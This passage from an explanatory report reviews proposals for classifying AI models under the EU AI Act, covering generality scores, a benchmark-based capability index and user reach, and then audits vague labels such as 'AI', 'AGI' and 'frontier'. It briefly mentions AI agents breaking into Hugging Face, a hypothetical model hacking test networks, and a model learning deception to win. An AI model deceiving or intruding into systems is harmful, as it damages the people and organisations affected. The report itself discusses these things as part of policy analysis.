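- attention and search, such as finding the relevant facts in a long document
- comprehension and compositional expression, which means understanding and producing language or other meaningful content
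- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as working out a rule from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

One test for whether a model is general-purpose first excludes any model that can't take instructions for flexible tasks, such as a chess engine. It then uses ADeLe, the method that rates what each question demands, to find the level of demand at which a model succeeds half the time in each domain. The test combines these levels into one score, and a model above some threshold counts as general-purpose.

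The four levels could be combined using any of three averages. The *arithmetic mean* adds them and divides by four. The *geometric mean* multiplies them and takes the fourth root. The *harmonic mean* divides four by the sum of their reciprocals. A hypothetical model with levels of 6, 6, 6 and 1 would have an arithmetic mean of 4.75, a geometric mean of 3.83 and a harmonic mean of 2.67, so it would meet a threshold of 4 only on the arithmetic mean. The harmonic mean best fits the idea that a general model should have no serious gaps.

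For the 15 real models that Burden and colleagues examined, however, the choice of average hardly mattered. Five of them show the pattern:

| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 |

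The threshold matters much more than the choice of average. Eight of the 15 models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and only one, o1, at 4.5. The same models pass under all three averages at every threshold from 1 to 5, in steps of 0.25. Burden and colleagues therefore suggest the simplest average, the arithmetic mean. That is reasonable for these models, but a developer could later build a less balanced one, and the arithmetic mean would hide its weakness.

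Burden and colleagues don't prescribe a threshold, but they write that 4.0 fits regulatory expectations well and captures models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. In their own table, however, GPT-4o falls below 4.0 on all three averages. The distilled Qwen model passes, although it has only 14 billion parameters and few people would call it more general than GPT-4o. It probably benefits from having learned to reason step by step, which helps in several of the chosen domains. The four domains leave out planning, memory and social understanding, so a different selection might have put GPT-4o ahead.

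A threshold of 4.0 also fits poorly with the Act. Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats models as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters and their developers trained them on large amounts of data in the usual way. Nine of the 15 models have their size in their names, and it is at least a billion parameters in each case. Seven of these nine fall below 4.0, including Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters.

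Another option is to require a pass in three of the four domains. This would allow a model to fail in one domain, and the result would be easier to explain than an average. But Burden and colleagues found that changing the number of required passes by one could change the status of several models, so the choice of three also needs a justification.

Burden and colleagues hope to give the levels a clearer meaning by comparing them with people. On one version of the scale, only one person in 1,000 could do a task at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 4. A threshold of 4.0 would then be far stricter than the word "competently" suggests. The scores don't have that meaning yet, and establishing it would be hard. Testers would need around 100,000 people to confirm that one in 100,000 can do a task. They suggest extrapolating from easier tasks and recruiting experts for the hardest ones. For a legal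 category that should include most large language models, it would be simpler to set the threshold at a level that testers can check with a few hundred people.

### Measuring high-impact capabilities

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, propose a score for the next category up. They use principal component analysis to combine benchmark results into one number, and compare it with the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses. Their example uses four benchmarks:

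- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each.
- GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes.
- MATH-level-5 has the hardest problems from a widely used mathematics benchmark.
- HumanEval has short programming tasks.

With each result written as a share from 0 to 1, the formula is

$$\text{Score} = 2.60\,\text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27\,\text{GPQA} + 2.30\,\text{MATH} + 1.98\,\text{HumanEval} - 5.25$$

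The subtraction at the end makes the average model score about zero. For GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, this gives

$$2.60(0.735) + 3.27(0.439) + 2.30(0.476) + 1.98(0.902) - 5.25 \approx 0.98$$

and for Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral,

$$2.60(0.697) + 3.27(0.419) + 2.30(0.556) + 1.98(0.866) - 5.25 \approx 0.93$$

Hobbhahn and colleagues report 0.99 and 0.94 because they use unrounded weights. Mistral Large therefore falls just short of high-impact capabilities, although it solved more of the mathematics problems than GPT-4o (55.6% compared with 47.6%).

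The gap is too small to support a difference in legal duties. Mistral Large would have crossed the threshold with four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond, which has 198 questions. On a test of that length, a single run has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, or seven questions, from chance alone. The ranking also depends on how the results are weighted. GPT-4o leads by 63.8% to 63.5% in a plain average of the four results, but Mistral Large would lead if the weight of mathematics rose from 25% to 29% and the other three shared the rest equally.

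Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how robust the example's ranking of 33 models was by adding random errors of about 2.5 percentage points to every result. Only 9 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. The method is therefore good at separating strong models from weak ones. But a regulator mostly needs it for models near the threshold, where a single change in order is enough to change a company's duties. An easy improvement would be to set a margin around the threshold and test any model within it more thoroughly.

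The score and the compute threshold can also classify models in opposite ways. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies roughly $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold, but the model scored 0.52. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is below the threshold, but it scored 1.83. If GPT-4o's score marked the boundary, the compute threshold would include the weaker model and leave out the stronger one. This supports Hooker's criticism of relying on compute, but it doesn't undermine the case for using compute before benchmark results exist.

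Benchmark scores can understate a model's capability. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this fault and call the example a proof of concept. A company could produce the same fault deliberately to avoid regulation, but they reply that a poor public score would put off customers, and that the regulator's result should take precedence if it gets better performance with the same methods. The first reply works for question-and-answer tests that companies already advertise, but it is weaker if a company can show customers one set of results and officials another.

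Models would be tested in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The others would take the science and mathematics tests, and only those that scored well enough would go on to the rest, including expensive tests of agents. A review every six months would remove saturated benchmarks.

### Why a relative score doesn't measure harm

The threshold would also move at each review. GPT-4o was an arbitrary choice for February 2025, and Hobbhahn and colleagues thought OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July. The threshold would move because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model can therefore lose this label, just as it can stop being "frontier".

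A model's harm potential doesn't fall when the legal threshold rises. Suppose any model that scores 3 or more can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. In the first year, the best model scores 2.5 and the threshold for high-impact capabilities is 2, so the law covers some models that can't give such help. Three years later, the best model scores 8 and the threshold is 6. A model that scores 5 can give such help, but it no longer counts as having high-impact capabilities.

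The four benchmarks also don't test for dangerous knowledge, propensities or safeguards, and Hobbhahn and colleagues don't claim that they do. They exclude from their study the question of whether the score is a suitable way to identify systemic risk, and note that coding tests would be little use for assessing biological abilities.

A relative score is still a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first. The most advanced models are the most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before, and scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. A regulator who can examine only ten models should probably choose the ten with the highest scores. But the regulator would need fixed thresholds for particular dangers, like those in the companies' frameworks, to decide when a model no longer needs examining.

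### Counting a model's users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) deals with models that are widely used but not necessarily advanced. Their main concern is bias. If a chatbot always leans slightly towards one political view, each conversation may have a trivial effect, but millions of conversations could shift public opinion. They consider such risks less severe than those from frontier capabilities, but almost certainly present already. Covert persuasion had weak effects in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, which is some reason for caution about the size of the effect.

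They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Each month, a company that offers models to more than some minimum number of users would report three figures for each model:

1. the number of registered users who sent it more than a set number of requests through an app or website
2. the number of internet addresses that did the same without registering
3. the number of customers who sent it more than a set number of requests through a programming interface

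Officials would add up the figures from all companies that offer the model. Röttger and colleagues expect the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count towards systemic risk only when a model had millions of users.

Both app operators and model developers have to report user numbers because one customer of a programming interface may serve many people. Suppose a developer has 3 million users on its own website and 10,000 interface customers, one of which runs a homework app with 2 million users. The developer's figures alone give a reach of 3.01 million. If the app's operator reports too, the total is 5.01 million. Some people may use both services and be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to matter little. They reject surveys because users often don't know which model they are talking to, and download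 counts because a download doesn't show how many people use a model.

This measure is practical, but it leaves out people who are affected by a model without using it, such as someone who reads an AI-written article or a job applicant whom an AI system rejects. Röttger and colleagues exclude such people because otherwise the major models would reach almost every internet user. That is sensible for studying biased chatbots, but for hiring or lending it would be better to count the decisions a system makes, since a single employer can use one program to reject thousands of people.

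The Act itself contains a much lower figure: 10,000 registered business users in the EU. When the Commission considers whether to designate a model, it must presume a high impact on the EU market if the model is available to at least that many. It must also consider the number of registered end users. Neither number depends on how often people use the model or for what, so a nearly harmless translation model available to 10,000 registered business users would meet the threshold.

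Designating a popular model would also trigger duties designed mainly for more capable ones, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, which does not reduce bias. Röttger and colleagues examined a draft of the EU's code of practice for such models and found that it gave priority to risks from frontier capabilities and treated discrimination and harm to democracy as secondary. But the code's general requirements to assess and reduce risks could cover bias, so designation could still be useful if officials insisted on relevant tests.

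### Is high capability enough for systemic risk?

The Act's text supports two readings. On the first, high-impact capabilities are enough for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. Article 51 requires this classification if a model meets either of two conditions, and the first condition mentions only capabilities. Recital 111 supports this reading because it treats a significant impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities.

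On the second reading, high-impact capabilities are necessary for systemic risk but not sufficient. The definition also requires a significant impact on the EU market, due to the model's reach or to actual or foreseeable harm. Recital 110 says that systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. Article 52 lets a provider argue that, exceptionally, its model has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This provision would make little sense if high-impact capabilities were always enough.

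The difference would matter for a developer that offered one of the world's best models only to 50 vetted hospitals. The model would belong in the systemic-risk category straight away on the first reading, whereas on the second the developer could point to its few users, strong safeguards and limited purpose. The first reading seems stronger as a starting point, because Article 52 leaves it to the provider to argue that its model is an exception. On that reading, the label "with systemic risk" is a presumption based on capability that applies before the provider assesses the risks.

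It is less clear whether the Commission could designate a mediocre model with 100 million users. Article 51 allows designation based on an equivalent "impact", and the list of criteria includes reach. Yet the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which a mediocre model doesn't have. Röttger and colleagues conclude only that taking reach into account may have a legal basis. A provider that challenged its designation in court would have a serious argument.

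## Audits of language: how broad labels affect research and policy

The AI Act defines "systemic risk", which gives courts a starting point for interpreting the term, but readers told that "AI fails at diagnosis" or that a model is "powerful" usually have no definition to look up. Two audits of academic papers found that researchers often omit important details about the system they studied and then draw conclusions about AI in general. Experiments on wording give mixed evidence about how much such labels affect readers.

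### Papers that test older models

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined research published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 records that matched keywords such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT". They kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on a practical task, for example in medicine, law, education or coding. They then used a language model to identify, from each paper's title and abstract, which models had been tested and whether the conclusion was about those models or about AI as a whole.

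For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor compared the best model tested with the best model available at the time of the test, using scores on Epoch AI's index. The median gap was 10.45 points. The best score rose by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the typical paper was about ten months of progress behind. The gap also widened by about 4 points a year, so the models researchers tested improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best ones.

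An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew a conclusion about AI in general (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%), and the odds of an abstract doing so rose by 23% a year. Gringras and Salahshoor give an invented example of how such conclusions can mislead. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. Their abstract states that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor might conclude that no AI can help with diagnosis, and another reader might conclude that AI is too weak to be dangerous. Neither conclusion follows from a test of one model, and a model that misdiagnoses patients might still be able to break into a hospital's computers.

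The size of the lag is uncertain, mainly because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of the tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap would have been 14.84 points if they had assumed no delay and 3.83 if they had assumed a year. Among 746 papers with a stated date and a model on Epoch's index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may be more careful than most, so 3.52 could be too low for the whole literature, but it is the only one of these figures that doesn't depend on assumed test dates.

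A paper isn't wrong just because the models it tested lag behind the best available. Some delay is unavoidable when publication takes months, and a hospital that can only afford a cheap model needs to know how well that model works. Gringras and Salahshoor do not claim that newer models would have reversed any particular result. They expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the best than other papers had, but found no significant difference. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that AI fails in these papers only because the models are old.

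Missing details about the set-up are harder to excuse. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts specified whether the mode was on. Gringras and Salahshoor think two sentences would usually be enough to give the exact model version, the level of AI the claim is about and whether reasoning was on.

### Research on AI in government

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviews 91 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025. It sorts the systems into five types because the type affects who can find a fault and who is responsible for it.

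| Type | How it works | Example | Where a fault may lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write the rules | Florida's system for deciding who qualifies for benefits | A rule that somebody coded wrongly |
| Glass-box | It learns rules that experts can inspect | A score for the risk of child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | A pattern in old records, which auditors can see in the model |
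| Black-box | It learns rules that even experts can't inspect | Amazon's abandoned tool for screening job applications | A hidden pattern that testers can find only by studying the results |
| General-purpose | Developers train it broadly, and others adapt it | New York City's chatbot for business owners | The outside company's model, the city's instructions or a lack of local testing |
| Agentic | It carries out a series of actions | Estonia's planned assistant for public services | Any step in a long process |

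A paper on New York's chatbot or Florida's benefits system could call either one simply "AI", though their errors may need different fixes. The chatbot wrongly told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, and the city couldn't fix this by correcting one line of code, as Florida might with a faulty benefits rule.

In 50 of the 91 papers (55%), Rystrøm and colleagues could not tell which type of AI the researchers had studied. In 31%, the researchers motivated their work with one type and then studied another, for example by warning about mysterious risk scores before examining a simple calculator. In 41%, at least one conclusion was broader than the evidence supported. Many researchers wrote, for instance, that a government needs large amounts of good data to "train AI". An agency needs such data if it builds its own black-box system, but not if it buys a ready-made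 chatbot.

These figures are probably low, because a second coder checked every problem the first had flagged and could remove flags but not add them. The second coders removed 20 of 148 flags, though they knew what the first coder had decided. A single loose claim was enough to count against a whole paper, so the 41% doesn't mean that four in ten papers reached a wrong main conclusion. None of the papers studied an AI agent, partly because recent work has had little time to collect citations.

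Rystrøm and colleagues also warn against too much detail. Most officials don't need to know the exact learning method behind a risk score, and specifying it can make it less clear how widely the results apply. They recommend distinguishing two systems only when the difference affects public values such as accountability or equal treatment. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) makes a similar argument about legislation. A chatbot that talks to children and an algorithm that sets grocery prices cause different harms, so they need different rules even though people call both AI.

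### Does the choice of word change what people think?

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether people judge a system differently when only its name changes. In their first experiment, 397 people each rated one of ten terms. "Artificial intelligence" was rated as more complex than a "computer" or an "automated system", and as more competent than an "algorithm" or "machine learning". But the term made no significant difference when people judged whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness.

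The second experiment had 622 participants. Most read about a system that either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated call-centre staff from recordings of their calls, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. Average trust in the system that evaluated staff ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 depending on the term used for it, and was highest for "sophisticated statistical model". For the system that assigned work, the range was 4.60 to 5.28, and trust was lowest for that same term. The task affected trust more than the term did, since even the least trusted term for assigning work scored higher than the most trusted one for evaluating staff. Answers to a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just showed no effect of the term.

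A more recent experiment found a much smaller effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half the versions used human-like language, such as the statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The others referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about matters such as who is to blame for harm, whether humans could lose control of AI and whether it will replace workers. On 12 of the 13 measures, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the two styles.

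Another 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Reading can therefore change people's views within a single session, though apparently more through content than style.

The two studies' results may differ because Langer and colleagues told people little about the system apart from its name, while participants in the later study had several pages of facts. If so, a label has the most influence when readers see little else, as in a headline. This explanation is tentative because the studies also varied different kinds of words. Neither tested "powerful", "frontier" or "high-risk", and Hou and colleagues note that small effects could add up over months of reading.

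### AGI

Terms can also influence policy when policymakers adopt them. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that "general-purpose AI" is a central category in the EU AI Act and that the UK focused its 2023 AI Safety Summit on "frontier AI".

"AGI" is probably the most disputed term. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that it makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They describe six traps, including these:

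- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume that they want the same thing. "Generality" alone can refer to the variety of tasks, the variety of data or the ability to learn something new, among other meanings.
- Bad science: if nobody has specified what AGI is, no experiment can refute a claim about progress towards it.
- Hidden values: a definition can look purely technical although it depends on a judgement about which abilities matter.
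- Generality debt: developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, and somebody has to do that work later.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend several specific goals in place of a single vague one. Their criticism is strongest when people use "AGI" without defining it. It applies less to definitions that list conditions others can check, such as Amodei's definition of "powerful AI", although somebody still has to choose the conditions. They credit Morris and colleagues, who proposed the "Levels of AGI", with discussing the disagreements openly.

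The word "general" can also lead people to infer that a system that can attempt almost anything does it all at a human level. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever regretted the company's emphasis on the term for a related reason, according to a comment quoted under *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He considered GPT-3 general but was not comfortable calling it AGI, because people also expect human-level competence.

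The opposite mistake is to think that a system is safe because it isn't AGI yet. The agents that broke into Hugging Face only had to be good enough at hacking, which doesn't require matching humans at everything. A policy expert quoted in the post dislikes language that suggests a single point at which the risks become catastrophic.

### Frontier AI

"Frontier" is useful for discussing the most advanced models at a given time, and *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* recommends it for that purpose. But the term can lead people to assume wrongly that any model behind the frontier is safe. A model can lose the label because better ones appear, without becoming any less dangerous, as with the EU's category of high-impact capabilities. The post adds that a larger and more varied group of people will probably have access to models behind the frontier.

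Some writers avoid this problem by defining the term differently. In a 2023 paper that the post discusses, Anderljung and colleagues use "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A model could meet that definition even if a dozen others were better. But if a law were written with one meaning in mind and officials applied the other, it could cover the wrong models.

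Critics also object that "frontier" is the AI industry's own term, which leading developers used in naming their Frontier Model Forum, and one person consulted for the post associated it with American colonial expansion. These concerns about tone are reasonable, but they matter less for safety than the risk of overlooking older models. The post suggests "advanced AI" as a more neutral default, as long as the speaker explains what counts as advanced. "Powerful AI" may sound more exciting or more frightening, which could encourage companies to race, increase support for precautions, or both.

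### Intelligence or capabilities

Some people concerned about catastrophic risks prefer the term "capabilities" to "intelligence". Discussions of intelligence often turn into arguments about whether a machine is conscious or really understands anything, and listeners who decide that it doesn't may wrongly conclude that it can't be dangerous. A program that can break into a bank causes the same loss whether or not it understands money. On this view, "superhuman capabilities" is a better phrase than "superintelligence" because people can ask which capabilities the speaker means.

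The main reply is that "capabilities" makes skills sound like optional extras, so deception seems like an item on a list that is easy to leave out. A phrase such as "cognitive ability" may better explain why skills develop together, since planning and understanding people are useful for both honest work and deceit. A chess program, for example, might learn to mislead its opponent simply because that helps it win.

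Evidence that benchmark scores rise together gives this reply some support, although Burnham pointed out that developers may just be improving separate skills at the same time. "Capabilities" therefore seems the better word for what a system can do, as long as nobody assumes a developer can remove one skill without affecting the others.

### The case for broad labels

Short labels help people notice a subject. Langer and colleagues speculate that the European Commission's "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" would have attracted less interest if they had been about "Trustworthy Computer Programs". IE University's *Why the Term 'Artificial Intelligence' Is Misleading* describes the vagueness of "artificial intelligence" as an obstacle to regulation now, but acknowledges that it may once have helped the field grow. Legislators also need broad terms because a list of today's models would not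 cover future systems.

A broad statement can also be correct. If a problem affects every system that learns from data, researchers don't need to list the systems. Because many skills improve together, a single index is good enough for some purposes. Gringras and Salahshoor criticise other researchers for broad claims, but they used a single index themselves to compare the models in thousands of papers, calling it the "least-bad option".

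Profiles have problems of their own. A busy official may ignore a page of scores, and a company can advertise whichever one looks best. Suppose ten models are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. Each model has a 10% chance of coming first on any one scale. On a profile with 18 independent scales, the chance that a given model comes first on at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

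so nearly every company could claim to lead the field in something. A single index chosen in advance would give them less room to do this.

These are good reasons to have short labels, but a label that names the ability, such as "critical for hacking", is short too.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

Suppose someone says of an invented model, X: "This powerful model is dangerous." A more useful version would state the task, its difficulty, how reliably X succeeds, who can use it, what safeguards it has and when the tests took place:

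> In tests in November 2026, X broke into 6 of 20 simulated company networks without human help. A skilled attacker would need about two days for each network. Anyone with a paid subscription can use X. Its filters stopped 92 of 100 malicious hacking requests from testers.

A security team could use this to decide how urgently to strengthen its network, and a critic could ask whether the simulated networks were realistic. It leaves out how many people would try to misuse X and how much damage they would do, so it isn't a full estimate of risk. It is too long for a headline, but "AI model breaks into 6 of 20 test networks" would fit.
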